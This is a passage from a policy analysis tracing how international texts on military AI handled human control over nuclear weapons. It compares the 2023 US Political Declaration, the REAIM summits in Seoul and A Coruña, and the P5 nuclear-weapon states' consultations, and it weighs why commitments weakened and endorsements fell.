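This version had 12 guidelines, reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The second, on nuclear weapons, used the formula of the 2022 P3 paper with one important change. The P3 had said of their own weapons that "we will maintain" human control and involvement, whereas the State Department wrote that "states should maintain" them. This wording let countries without nuclear weapons support the principle, and let countries with them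 endorse it without joining a Western statement that condemned Russia.

The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* immediately called the sentence a "cardinal proposal" of the declaration. But Depp points out that no other country publicly signed up to the February text.

### What changed by November

American diplomats spent the next months negotiating a version that other states would accept. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) contains the full text and a commentary on each paragraph. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons who had helped develop the declaration, wrote the paper with Chris Jenks, an army legal adviser who had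 not.

The nuclear sentence was the second of 12 guidelines in the February version, but it is gone from the November version. None of the ten November measures, lettered A to J, mentions nuclear weapons, nor do the introduction and the closing list of commitments.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | States should keep human control and involvement in critical actions | No mention |
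| Human judgment | Personnel should take appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Personnel should take appropriate care |
| Systems with serious consequences | Senior officials oversee "all" of them | Senior officials oversee them "effectively and appropriately" |
| Data and design methods | Auditable | Transparent and auditable, for the state's own defence personnel |
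| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce it |
| Switching a system off | Designers should build in the ability | Given as one example of a suitable safeguard |
| Protecting civilians | No specific measure | States should consider how AI could help |
| Exports | Future talks should cover them | No mention |

Depp regards the loss of the nuclear sentence as far more important than the other changes, which he considers either improvements or very minor. He is a little too generous about those other changes. The new text is better on transparency and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But the negotiators also dropped the words "appropriate levels of human judgment", which resemble the standard the United States applies to its conventional weapons. The text still asks that operators receive enough training to make "context-informed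 judgments", but it no longer asks states to ensure any particular level of human judgment. The ability to switch systems off, previously a design requirement, is now only an example.

Depp seems to be mistaken in writing that the new version abandoned the commitment to keep discussing how to put the guidelines into practice and to promote them to other countries. The negotiators moved both promises from the numbered measures to a separate list of things that endorsing states will do, and left out only the part about exports.

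### Why the nuclear sentence disappeared

The usual explanation, from Depp, is that many of the signatories were reluctant to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. A government that wants to abolish these weapons may not want to sign a sentence on how to use them responsibly, because such a sentence implies that some states will keep them.

This is an analyst's account, and Steene and Jenks do not discuss the deletion, although one of them worked on the text. It is still plausible, because Austria and Ireland, for example, endorsed the November version and belong to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. If Depp is right, the sentence was deleted because of countries without nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers' objections had little to do with it.

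The American effort continued after the deletion. CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, a November 2023 article on the relaunch, reported that the United States had also asked other nations to agree that humans stay in control of nuclear weapons. Depp suggested moving the sentence to P5 talks, since those states would have to act on it. He also wanted India, Israel and Pakistan to join the P3 statement or issue their own policies.

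The November text applies to nuclear systems, even though it never mentions them. Steene and Jenks, two lawyers and policy advisers, quote an American fact sheet stating that the norms apply "across military domains, regardless of a system's functionality". They also explain that "military AI capabilities" includes decision support for leaders at every level. A program that sorts missile warnings for a president would surely count, so an endorsing government has promised to test it throughout its life, have senior officials oversee its development and train its users not to trust it blindly.

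These measures are in some ways more practical than the sentence that the negotiators removed. A state could keep a promise of human involvement by having an officer glance at a screen before passing on a warning. Training and testing affect whether his check is useful. But the declaration lets each government decide what is "appropriate", and only a state's own defence staff need to be able to audit its systems. Other countries cannot find out whether a nuclear-armed endorser has done what it promised.

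### The declaration's endorsers and present status

Accounts differ slightly on the starting number of states. Steene and Jenks give 32, Depp mentions 31 original signatories, and the CNAS headline refers to the United States and 30 others. The difference may depend on whether the United States is counted. The number grew quickly, reaching 54 by March 2024, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a note from the American law firm Akin Gump.

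More than half of the endorsers were European, though Japan, Singapore, Liberia, Libya and the Dominican Republic also signed. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) lists France and the United Kingdom as endorsers, so all three members of the P3 support it. India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia are not listed. Depp warned that "talking only to those who already agree does little to change behavior", which is plainly true for nuclear weapons because the three nuclear-armed states that endorsed the declaration had already made a stronger promise in 2022.

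Endorsing states promise to apply the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they apply them. They also agreed to meet regularly, a commitment missing from the early REAIM texts. The State Department hosted the first meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries. Only 54 states had endorsed the declaration, so some countries must have attended as observers. The endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

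It is unclear what has happened to these groups since then, including whether they still meet under the second Trump administration. The declaration has no expiry date, so a government's endorsement stands until withdrawn. The United States declined to endorse a separate text at the third REAIM summit in February 2026. This did not withdraw its support for the 2023 declaration, but it suggests that the United States has lost interest in this kind of commitment.

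### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea's foreign and defence ministries held the second REAIM summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with government representatives from more than 90 states. The summit produced the *REAIM Blueprint for Action* (2024), which brought back the nuclear sentence that the United States had dropped ten months earlier. The text has 20 paragraphs in three parts, which cover the effects of AI on peace and security, responsible use in practice, and future governance.

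The Blueprint goes further than the Call to Action. It states that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and calls for staff who use AI to be able to understand, explain and trace what it produces. Its endorsers commit to further talks on testing, oversight and training. It also encourages legal reviews and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to lower the risk of misunderstanding. But it stresses that none of this should hold back military research and innovation, and it asks for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" to governance.

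Outside summaries sometimes make the Seoul Blueprint sound firmer than it is. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists "meaningful human control" among the principles adopted in Seoul on its background page for the third summit. The Blueprint does not use that phrase. It calls for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgment and control over the use of force. The difference matters to governments such as Russia's, which opposes using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements.

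Paragraph 5 deals with nuclear weapons and has three parts. In the first, the endorsers stress the need to keep AI from helping states or terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. In the second, they emphasise that AI should support, and not hinder, disarmament and arms control. The third repeats the earlier P3 formula and says it is "especially crucial" to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to ..." a state's sovereign decisions on "nuclear weapons employment".

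The Blueprint's paragraph on nuclear weapons has the same scope as the American pledge of 2022. Both cover the information behind a decision and the steps that carry it out, and neither lists the "critical" actions. "Employment" means use, so decisions to move weapons or raise their alert level are included only if they count as part of a decision to use them. Both texts leave room for AI in early warning.

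The endorsers' commitments did become less firm. In 2022, three governments said what they would do with their own weapons. In February 2023, the State Department said what states should do, and in Seoul the endorsers only stressed the importance of doing it. Most of the Seoul endorsers have no nuclear weapons and could hardly have promised more, but the looser wording also applies to the nuclear-armed states among them.

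The Seoul text also adds a reservation at the end of the sentence, so that human control is crucial "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This seems to answer the objection that Depp had reported a few months earlier. A government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons could now support human control over them without seeming to accept them as permanent. The weaker verb may also have helped, as may the choice of South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, as host. This is only a guess from the wording, but it would explain why more than 60 states accepted in Seoul what many had resisted the year before.

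Press reports made the provision look broader in one way and narrower in another. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quoted it as calling for human control "for all actions... concerning nuclear weapons employment". Without the omitted words, the provision seems to cover every action connected with nuclear use, rather than only the critical ones. The cut also removes "informing", the word that extends the provision beyond the final decision. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) made the same cut and described the text as a promise to keep nuclear weapons "solely in human control", which is more than anyone agreed to.

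South Korea drew little attention to the Blueprint's paragraph on nuclear weapons. Its foreign ministry's summary covers international law, accountability, reliability and explainability, but leaves out nuclear weapons. According to ThePrint, South Korean officials said the Blueprint had much in common with the American declaration. On nuclear weapons, this was true only of the declaration's February 2023 version, which the United States had already replaced. Unlike the ministry's summary, RSIS (2025) singled out human control over nuclear weapons as one of three points in the Blueprint that could matter for later rules, along with legal reviews and the handling of data.

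### Which nuclear-armed states accepted the Blueprint

The South Korean ministry reports that 61 states supported the Blueprint but does not name them. Roughly a third of the governments present therefore did not support it. RSIS confirms that the United States endorsed it, and the Arms Control Association's factsheet records endorsements by the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan, which makes four of the nine nuclear-armed states.

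The Blueprint added much only for Pakistan, since the other three states had already made the same promise in firmer language. Pakistan is outside both the P5 and the NPT, so REAIM gave it a rare chance to support the principle alongside other nuclear-armed states.

Russia made its first specific statement on human control of nuclear weapons only in 2026, so it cannot have accepted the sentence in Seoul. It is harder to tell whether India and Israel signed without a list of endorsers, but the Arms Control Association names Pakistan as the only endorser outside the NPT, which suggests that neither did. Nothing suggests that North Korea signed.

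China took part in both early summits. It endorsed the Call to Action in 2023, as the American Journal of International Law reports with reference to the Dutch government's list, and it sent a delegation to Seoul but did not endorse the Blueprint. RSIS also reports that China and the United States both supported the first text and only the United States supported the second. Many press accounts have since wrongly claimed that China stayed out of both summits, probably by applying coverage of Seoul to the 2023 summit as well.

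China may have left because of the nuclear sentence in paragraph 5, the most striking addition to the second text. It may have objected to the sentence's wider scope, since two months after Seoul Xi agreed with Biden on a narrower one that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But China may equally have disliked one of the other 19 paragraphs, or have preferred to deal directly with the United States on a matter that concerns its own arsenal.

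## The 2026 REAIM summit in A Coruña and the fall in support

In Seoul, 61 governments had called human control over the use of nuclear weapons "especially crucial". The next REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The drafters left nuclear weapons out of the final text, *Pathways to Action*, and fewer governments endorsed it.

The organisers had scheduled the summit for the second half of 2025 but held it in 2026. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Summit 2026*, said the aim was to turn principles governments had already agreed on into "effective and tangible measures". The organisers have not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

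### Who endorsed the text

By the close of the summit, 35 of the 85 countries attending had endorsed the text, according to Waldersee's Reuters article *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS counted 40 on 26 February. By July, the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 countries. Australia, Japan and Kenya were among the eleven that joined after the summit. Costa Rica seems to have withdrawn. It is among the first 35 in *Más de 30 Estados firman un manifiesto para que la IA en* (2026), from the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, but is missing from the ministry's list.

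The first-day total was 43% below Seoul's 61, but by July the total was about a quarter below it. Most news reports used the first figure or one close to it, so they made the drop look worse than it turned out to be. The July total is still clearly below Seoul's, and it is also lower than the 57 who endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague.

France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear-armed states listed as endorsing the text, and all three did so on the first day. This was the first REAIM summit at which the United States and China both declined to endorse. India, Israel and North Korea are not on the list. As far as is known, the United States is the only nuclear-armed state that endorsed the Seoul text but not this one.

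### Principles and practical measures

REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) has 28 numbered paragraphs. The first seven cover the benefits and risks of military AI and the endorsers' view of REAIM's purpose. The other 21 set out principles and measures. The endorsers only "invite" states, companies and others to adopt these, although Waldersee calls the text a commitment. The drafters in Seoul had also phrased their text as an invitation.

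The principles on international law and human responsibility are similar to those in the Seoul text. The endorsers also want militaries to be "responsible by design", which means considering these requirements from the first planning stage until a system is retired. In one new passage, they warn that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking that it works as intended. They refer here to artificial general intelligence and "even Artificial Superintelligence", neither of which appears in the Seoul text.

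The practical measures are more specific than anything in the earlier documents. In Seoul, governments had promised further discussion of testing, oversight and training. In A Coruña, they recommended that:

- the staff who will use a system help to develop and test it, and train on it before any operation
- militaries assess the risks before deployment and update the assessment as conditions change
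- testers tie each system to the particular uses for which they have tested it
- militaries keep audit trails and have a way to report incidents
- each government appoint someone to coordinate the work, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer".

Some of this would be useful in nuclear command. Restricting a system to uses for which it has passed tests resembles the barriers against "function creep" that the Federation of American Scientists proposed. The drafters did not exempt nuclear systems, so France, Pakistan and Britain have in principle endorsed this for their own nuclear systems, though they can reasonably say that nobody had nuclear weapons in mind.

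The text recommends voluntary confidence-building measures between states. Governments could share their policies and methods of legal review, hold joint exercises, visit each other's facilities and consider "crisis-communication arrangements". Nearly all of these come with a qualification, such as "where feasible" or "consistent with national security", so a government could endorse the whole list and carry out very little of it.

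### What happened to the nuclear sentence

*Pathways to Action* does not contain the word "nuclear". It drops all of paragraph 5 of REAIM's 2024 Blueprint for Action, including its sentence on human control. It also drops the phrase "human control" from the rest of the text and refers instead to human judgement and human involvement.

| Subject | Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 |
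|---|---|---|
| Decisions on nuclear use | "Especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in all critical actions | No mention |
| Weapons of mass destruction | States should prevent AI from helping them spread | No mention |
| Arms control and disarmament | AI should support both | No mention |
| People's role in using force | Appropriate involvement, including "human judgement and control" | Appropriate involvement, depending on the situation |
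| Decision support | An application that deserves attention | Should support human judgement, not replace it |
| Escalation | A risk | A risk; states should consider arrangements for crisis communication |

The A Coruña text arguably still includes the sentence on nuclear weapons by reference. Its endorsers say they are "building on" the Hague and Seoul documents and want to put the principles in them into practice. Human control over nuclear weapons is one of those principles, so the endorsers may not have needed to repeat it.

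This argument is weak because the drafters repeated other principles from Seoul, including those on international law and accountability, but dropped the nuclear one. None of the 21 paragraphs of principles and measures puts it into practice. A government that had rejected the Blueprint because of paragraph 5 could also endorse *Pathways to Action* without changing its position. However, nobody has withdrawn the Blueprint, and the governments that endorsed it in 2024 are still on record as supporting human control.

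The Seoul sentence had set one standard for every action critical to a nuclear decision. The closest substitute is paragraph 12, which covers decision support, a subject the narrower national promises leave out. But it makes the "nature and degree" of human involvement depend on the context, the system's abilities, the operators' training and fatigue, and the balance of risks and benefits. One government could conclude that nuclear decisions need the most human involvement because the stakes are so high, while another could conclude that a ten-minute warning leaves room for very little.

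Neither Spain nor its partners seem to have explained the omission in public. RSIS finds it unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals, and notes that none of them voted for a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear risks. But RSIS is discussing a legally binding agreement on human control, which an expert commission had proposed before the summit. The Seoul sentence was not binding, and four nuclear-armed states had accepted it. Three of them, France, Pakistan and Britain, could have endorsed it again without giving anything up.

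Objections from states without nuclear weapons are a more likely reason. The host governments held five regional consultations before the summit. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), attended all five and summarised them in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026). She reports that a number of Latin American and Caribbean governments worried that the nuclear language in the Blueprint could legitimise nuclear weapons. Their region is a nuclear-weapon-free zone and has long campaigned against the weapons. So the reservation in the Seoul text about "a world free of nuclear weapons" had not satisfied everyone. American negotiators had removed a sentence similar to the Blueprint's nuclear language from their own declaration in 2023, reportedly because of the same concern about legitimising the weapons.

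Governments elsewhere wanted REAIM to do more. Some described the link between AI and nuclear weapons as a "low hanging fruit" and suggested informal dialogue and regional confidence-building measures. Several asked that future REAIM texts acknowledge how sensitive the subject was. Leaving the subject out was easier, particularly as the Latin American consultation took place in December 2025, less than two months before the summit. If the drafters hoped to win over that region, they had little success, since only Chile, Ecuador and Panama are on the July list.

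### Why fewer governments signed

China's refusal cannot explain the fall since Seoul, because China had not endorsed the Blueprint either. The American refusal directly accounts for one lost signature. The other countries that dropped out are hard to identify without a list of the Seoul endorsers.

Waldersee reports no reason from Washington or Beijing, so any explanation has to be inferred from what they have done elsewhere. The Trump administration has been wary of international rules on AI. It argued at the UN in 2025 that letting the organisation determine the future of AI would grossly violate national sovereignty. It also stopped work on the 2023 Political Declaration soon after taking office, which is probably why the declaration's three working groups have achieved so little. But Just Security notes that the United States has not rejected REAIM as it has rejected a UN role, and American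 representatives took part in a REAIM consultation in June 2025. The refusal is also weak evidence about American nuclear policy, because the text had no nuclear provision and three months later the administration repeated its promise to keep a human in the loop.

China supports a new UN process on military AI, so it may prefer to negotiate there. This is also an inference, and it does not explain why China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023.

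There is better evidence about the other governments' reasons. Several unnamed delegates and attendees at the summit told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS, writing three weeks later, links the tension to fears that the United States might annex Greenland, and to disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies.

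The list of endorsers gives this explanation some support. It includes 22 of the 27 EU members, all but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. All five are on the EU's eastern edge, and several depend heavily on American protection, so they may not have wanted to sign something that the United States had refused to sign. However, Finland, Romania and Ukraine have at least as much reason to fear Russia, and they signed on the first day.

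Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, gave an explanation that would also fit this pattern. He told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each wants responsible limits on military AI but fears falling behind adversaries that accept none. He said Russia and China were moving very fast. Brekelmans is the only serving official to have given an explanation on the record, though he was describing a general problem. Governments faced the same dilemma in 2024, when 61 of them endorsed the Blueprint.

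Afina, who also advised on the summit process, gave Waldersee a simpler reason. Some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. This fits the change from Seoul to A Coruña well. A foreign ministry can approve a sentence about accountability without the defence ministry, but it would probably have to consult it about audit trails and incident reports. At the consultations, governments without a national policy on military AI had said that this kept them from endorsing the earlier texts. Some also said that they had first seen the Blueprint at the Seoul summit, too late to get approval at home. More detailed recommendations would have made approval harder to get.

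Some observers blame the fall in support on competition from the UN General Assembly, which began passing resolutions on military AI in 2024. RSIS calls this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored those resolutions and meant them to complement REAIM. Whatever the sponsors intended, other governments may still have to choose between the two forums. Afina reports that a significant number of states, across regions, preferred to negotiate within the UN, especially when they had little money and few staff for such meetings. They said so before the summit, so they were not explaining why they didn't sign. Even so, their preference means RSIS is too quick to dismiss competition from the UN.

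RSIS also thinks REAIM lost some momentum because of the delay. This is plausible but hard to test, and the later date gave governments more time to prepare. Strain with the United States and discomfort with the concrete measures remain the best-supported explanations for the fall in support, because they come from people involved in the summit.

### What REAIM has produced besides declarations

REAIM's most ambitious proposal on nuclear weapons came from its Global Commission, a group of experts in fields such as computer science, law, defence and ethics that had two years to make recommendations. HCSS, a Dutch think tank, served as its secretariat. The commission first met in person in July 2024 and held its last meeting in June 2025, alongside the NATO summit in The Hague, according to HCSS's *Fifth GC REAIM Meeting The Hague during the 2025 NATO Summit* (2025).

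The commission's 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, made five core recommendations, including a legally binding agreement to retain human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Such an agreement would have much greater legal force than the Seoul sentence but a narrower scope, since it would cover the decision to authorise use but not the information used to make it.

In *Pathways to Action*, the endorsing governments "take note" of the report and single out its emphasis on responsible design, risk and oversight, but do not mention its nuclear recommendation. RSIS finds that they adopted two of the report's five recommendations, which were to base military AI on law and ethics and to write national policies that keep people responsible for it. RSIS says they left out the other three, on the nuclear agreement, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network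 of experts. It may be a little harsh about the network, because the governments do recommend regional centres of excellence and directories of contacts.

The regional consultations have probably had more practical effect. The organisers held five in 2024 and five in 2025, and UNIDIR ran the 2025 discussions. Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, co-hosted one in Islamabad in June 2025. Participants worked through a fictional crisis in which they had to buy and use military AI and respond when something went wrong. Many governments that had refused to endorse the Blueprint kept coming to these meetings, which suggests that the number of endorsements understates the interest in REAIM.

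REAIM's effect on national policy is harder to establish. Governments told UNIDIR they had used the Call to Action and the Blueprint when writing national strategies and guidelines for their armed forces. Some said the discussions had informed their legal reviews of new weapons. African participants said the 2024 consultations had contributed to the many AI strategies that appeared on the continent over the next year or so.

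Afina treats these reports as proof of REAIM's impact, but they are weaker evidence than that. They come from officials who chose to take part, and in her account of the impact she names no government that changed a specific policy because of REAIM. She lists eight national AI strategies that participants brought up, including those of India, Kenya and Ghana, but some are general strategies that may not apply to the armed forces, and many governments would have written one anyway. South Korea and Spain, which hosted two of the summits, also paid for the study. None of her examples of impact concerns nuclear command.

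REAIM has also given UN bodies a way to reach companies. At the A Coruña summit, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a voluntary framework for how firms should behave when they develop military AI, with collaborators including Microsoft and Hitachi America (UNIDIR, 2026). UNIDIR was still looking for more partners to develop the framework after the summit, so it is too early to say whether firms will follow it.

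### Whether REAIM should continue

In June 2026, Kenya announced in Geneva that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027, according to *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026). Some observers had expected A Coruña to be the last. Kenya had already held two of the regional consultations, though it was not among the first 35 endorsers of *Pathways to Action*.

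The case for stopping is fairly strong. Governments have already written three texts, and the latest has the fewest endorsers, with neither the United States nor China among them. Russia, which organisers have kept out, told the UN exchanges in Geneva that REAIM was "destructive" and a way for a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on others. Russia has an obvious interest in saying so, but some participants in the consultations also saw REAIM as Western-led. Of the 45 endorsers in July, 28 are European even without counting Armenia, Georgia and Turkey, which will not reassure those participants. Most states at the Geneva exchanges wanted a new process inside the UN, and governments with small delegations cannot follow every forum.

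REAIM also has no secretariat to keep its records or answer questions between summits. Several governments told UNIDIR that they did not know whom to contact or what REAIM's long-term goals were.

Harjani, who also co-wrote the February RSIS commentary, thinks the summits are still worth holding. He argues that they suit technical subjects that would be out of place in the General Assembly, such as how to test military AI or how it affects commanders' decisions. They also include companies, which build much of the technology. He adds that, unlike REAIM, the UN exchanges have not yet produced specific points of agreement. The comparison is a bit unfair, since the first exchanges had taken place only three weeks before he wrote. REAIM's own agreement is also limited. In November 2026, SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) found that states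 had still not agreed, in REAIM or at the UN, on what policy outcomes they wanted.

Giving companies access also carries a risk. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns of regulatory capture, in which firms gain undue influence over the rules meant to restrain them. Governments can keep the formal power to decide and still depend on the firms to tell them what is technically possible.

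Harjani wants the fourth summit to do more than produce another declaration. He suggests working groups to write guidelines on particular issues, a permanent platform for the private sector, and larger regional consultations that would also train officials. Kenya seems to have similar aims. Its envoy, Philip Thigo, promised in The Standard's *Kenya to host global military AI Summit, a first for Africa* to "move beyond abstract conversations and focus on implementation". He expects the Nairobi summit to cover regional capabilities, institutions and standards for working with technology companies. Neither he nor Harjani mentions nuclear weapons as a subject for the summit.

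## The P5 process and the expert meetings around it

REAIM's organisers have kept Russia out of the summits, and neither China nor the United States endorsed the final text in A Coruña. All three take part in the P5 process, a series of closed meetings in which officials from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states discuss nuclear weapons. It is the obvious place for a joint promise of human control, and Depp suggested in 2024 that the United States propose its sentence on nuclear weapons there. But the five do not appear to have ever issued a joint text on AI, even though each had made some promise of its own by spring 2026.

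### How the process works

In February 2008, Britain's defence secretary proposed the first conference, and the P5 met in London on 3 and 4 September 2009. They discussed how to verify disarmament, how to respond to nuclear accidents, and how to share definitions and information about their nuclear doctrines, meaning their stated policies on what the weapons are for and when they might use them. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of documents on the treaty, includes public texts from ten formal conferences, the last held in Paris in December 2021.

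The five states take turns as chair, lately for about a year each. The chair convenes the meetings and usually reports on them. In the British chapter of the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), Sahil Shah describes the process as "a consultative forum, not a negotiating body". The process works by consensus, so any of the five can block a joint statement and can probably keep a subject off the agenda.

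Under-secretaries or deputy ministers attend some P5 sessions, and only technical experts attend others. Daryl Kimball reports in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) that heads of state have never attended, and that many experts consider the format too weak for present nuclear dangers.

The public record of P5 meetings has become much thinner. In 2016, the five published an 18-paragraph joint statement on subjects ranging from nuclear testing to North Korea. After that, usually only the chair reported on a meeting, and by 2024 its report might be a few sentences long. The *Editorial Preface* (2026) to the briefing book states that the process issued regular joint positions until 2016 and has been unable to do so more recently. This is broadly right, but the five did agree on a joint communiqué in December 2021, and their leaders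 issued a joint statement a month later.

### The meetings since 2024

| Date and place | Chair | Subjects in the public record |
|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024, Riyadh | Russia | None |
| 23 July 2024, Geneva | Russia | None |
| 4 December 2024, Dubai | China | Nuclear doctrines |
| Two meetings, the later one in December 2025 | United Kingdom | Doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk, practical steps to reduce it |
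| Week of 5 October 2026, New York | France | Doctrines and postures, according to unnamed diplomats; no government has described the talks |

None of these accounts mentions AI. Russia's report on the Riyadh meeting is a single sentence giving the date, place and names of the five countries. Its report on the Geneva meeting adds only that this was the last event of the Russian term and that China would soon take over. Officials may have talked about AI at either meeting without Russia reporting it.

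China did not mention human control in its report of the Dubai meeting, although Xi and Biden had agreed a sentence on it only 18 days earlier. By then, Russia was the only one of the five that had not said something specific on the subject. China reported only a "candid discussion" of doctrines, which the five agreed was useful for avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Either China did not try to get all five to adopt the sentence, or it tried and failed without saying so.

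Britain took over coordination of the P5 process in September 2025. In its national report of February 2026, it described "substantive exchanges" on doctrine and risk, and AI could have come up under either topic.

France has chaired the P5 process since the summer of 2026. The NPT review conference ended in May without an agreed document, but the head of the French delegation, Anne Lazar-Sury, said in her *Concluding remarks* (2026) that the five had committed there to hold a substantive dialogue to build confidence and reduce strategic risks, and to study risk-reduction measures that could directly help disarmament. This is France's account rather than a joint text. The French agenda, which the foreign minister announced in April, covers strategic risk, a halt to the production of fissile material for weapons, the treaty banning nuclear tests, and talks on a future security framework. AI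 is not a separate item but would fit under strategic risk.

### What the five have produced

The most tangible product of the P5 process is a glossary of nuclear terms. The five states set up a China-led working group on it in 2011, published a first edition for the 2015 review conference, and endorsed the second in December 2021. A glossary matters here because the lack of shared definitions is one of the main weaknesses of the national promises on AI. In 2023, Saltini could not tell whether the five meant the same thing by "human in the loop". A P5 entry on the term would settle that, or at least show where they differ. But the working group took about ten years to produce two editions on subjects the five had been discussing for decades.

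In 2013, under French leadership, the five also agreed on a common framework for their national reports on how they carry out the NPT. The United States, Russia and France all used their reports for the 2026 conference to state or recall their positions on human control, so the practice of reporting has arguably done more for the subject than any known P5 meeting. The P5 process does not deserve all the credit, because the NPT's members had asked for such reports in 2010, and the three governments could have published the same statements elsewhere.

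The five states have held exchanges on doctrine since the process began, and in 2021 they called these a "tangible risk reduction measure". Shah, however, describes them as mostly formal presentations that do not test how the other states interpret them. He proposes that each state present its understanding of another's doctrine, and that the other state then say what is right and wrong. This format would suit discussion of human control well. An American official could explain what he thinks China means by keeping "all relevant weapons systems" under human control, and a Chinese official would have to confirm or correct it.

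Shah also wants each government to publish official translations of its doctrinal documents in the languages of the other four. Readers who don't know Russian would then have one official wording of Russia's 2026 promise instead of two differing English versions.

The best-known product of the P5 process is the statement that the five states' leaders issued on 3 January 2022, apparently without meeting. They affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They said that nuclear weapons, while they exist, should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war. They also repeated that none of their weapons were targeted at each other or at any other state.

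The statement does not mention AI. In the closest passage, each state says it intends to strengthen its national measures against "unauthorized or unintended use" of nuclear weapons. This would cover software that launched a missile without an order. It is less clear that it covers a president who orders a strike because of a false software warning of incoming missiles, since he is authorised to give the order and intends to give it.

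States without nuclear weapons welcomed the statement but wanted more. The New Agenda Coalition called it an important signal and asked for concrete steps towards abolition. It warned that risk reduction with no direct link to disarmament feeds "the illusion that we can live with nuclear weapons indefinitely". This is close to the objection that reportedly led to the removal of the nuclear sentence from the American declaration in 2023, so a joint P5 promise on AI might well meet the same response. The Stockholm Initiative, another group that works for disarmament, was friendlier, and urged the five to consider its package of measures against nuclear risk.

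Russia invaded Ukraine about seven weeks after the leaders' statement.

### Why there is no joint text on AI

The briefing book reproduces P5 documents from 2009 to 2025, and none of them is a joint text on AI. Shah wrote in April 2026 of an "absence of structured P5 engagement" on the subject. The Arms Control Association knew of no active talks in July, and Kimball does not mention AI in his account of the October meeting. Most of these sources are in English, so a short notice on a Chinese or Russian government website might not appear in them. But a joint text by these five governments would be big news, and at least one of these observers would probably have noticed it.

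Wording should not prevent a joint declaration, since a sentence limited to the final decision would commit the five to little that they have not already accepted separately. Experts who met under the auspices of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss institute, argued in June 2024 that a declaration "ought to be achievable" because the five had already made such statements individually or, in the case of the P3, together. This claim about earlier statements was premature, because China and Russia had not yet said anything specific about nuclear weapons. It was more or less true after Russia's national report of 2026, but the five had still not issued a declaration.

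The war in Ukraine explains much of this. Shah describes a major rupture among the five that has deepened since 2022. The Western members have broadly refused "business as usual" with Russia, though some more strictly than others. Britain has been cautious about adding topics or sending more senior officials. After condemning Russia in their 2022 paper, the P3 would find it awkward to sign a new text with it on responsible nuclear behaviour, even if they agreed with all of its content.

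According to Shah, Russia has resisted agreeing to additional risk-reduction measures, and China has too, to a lesser extent, although by early 2026 both had become more willing to talk about particular tools. He says the five states mostly discuss what causes nuclear risk. They are unlikely to agree on that, because each sees the others as the cause.

China has long argued that the United States and Russia must disarm first because their arsenals are much larger. This should not prevent a pledge of human control, which would not limit the size of any country's arsenal. But China has also wanted a no-first-use treaty, which it proposed in the same month as the Riyadh meeting, and it may see a pledge of human control as a poor substitute.

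Thomas Countryman, a former senior State Department official, makes a different complaint about China. In the American chapter of the European Leadership Network's series, he writes that China resists direct security talks with the United States and treats its participation in the P5 process as an adequate replacement. That may be true in general, but on AI, China agreed on a sentence with the United States alone and, as far as is known, did nothing with it in the P5 process. Countryman also finds that neither China nor Britain showed enough ambition as chair. He had been more hopeful a year earlier, in *The Potential of the P5 Process* (2025).

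Secrecy hinders any discussion more detailed than a one-sentence statement. The Geneva experts listed several reasons why the five states were cautious about discussing AI in NC3, including confidentiality, competition, a belief that the technology was too immature to matter, and even denial that there was any risk. They thought that knowing how the others build their systems would ease tension, but admitted that governments have little reason to reveal this when relations are bad.

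The P5 states have shown each other sensitive sites before. In 2012, the United States showed the other four its centre in Washington that handles notifications under arms control agreements, and in 2014 China showed them its data centre for the nuclear test ban. However, both sites exist to share or check information with other countries, unlike the software inside a warning system.

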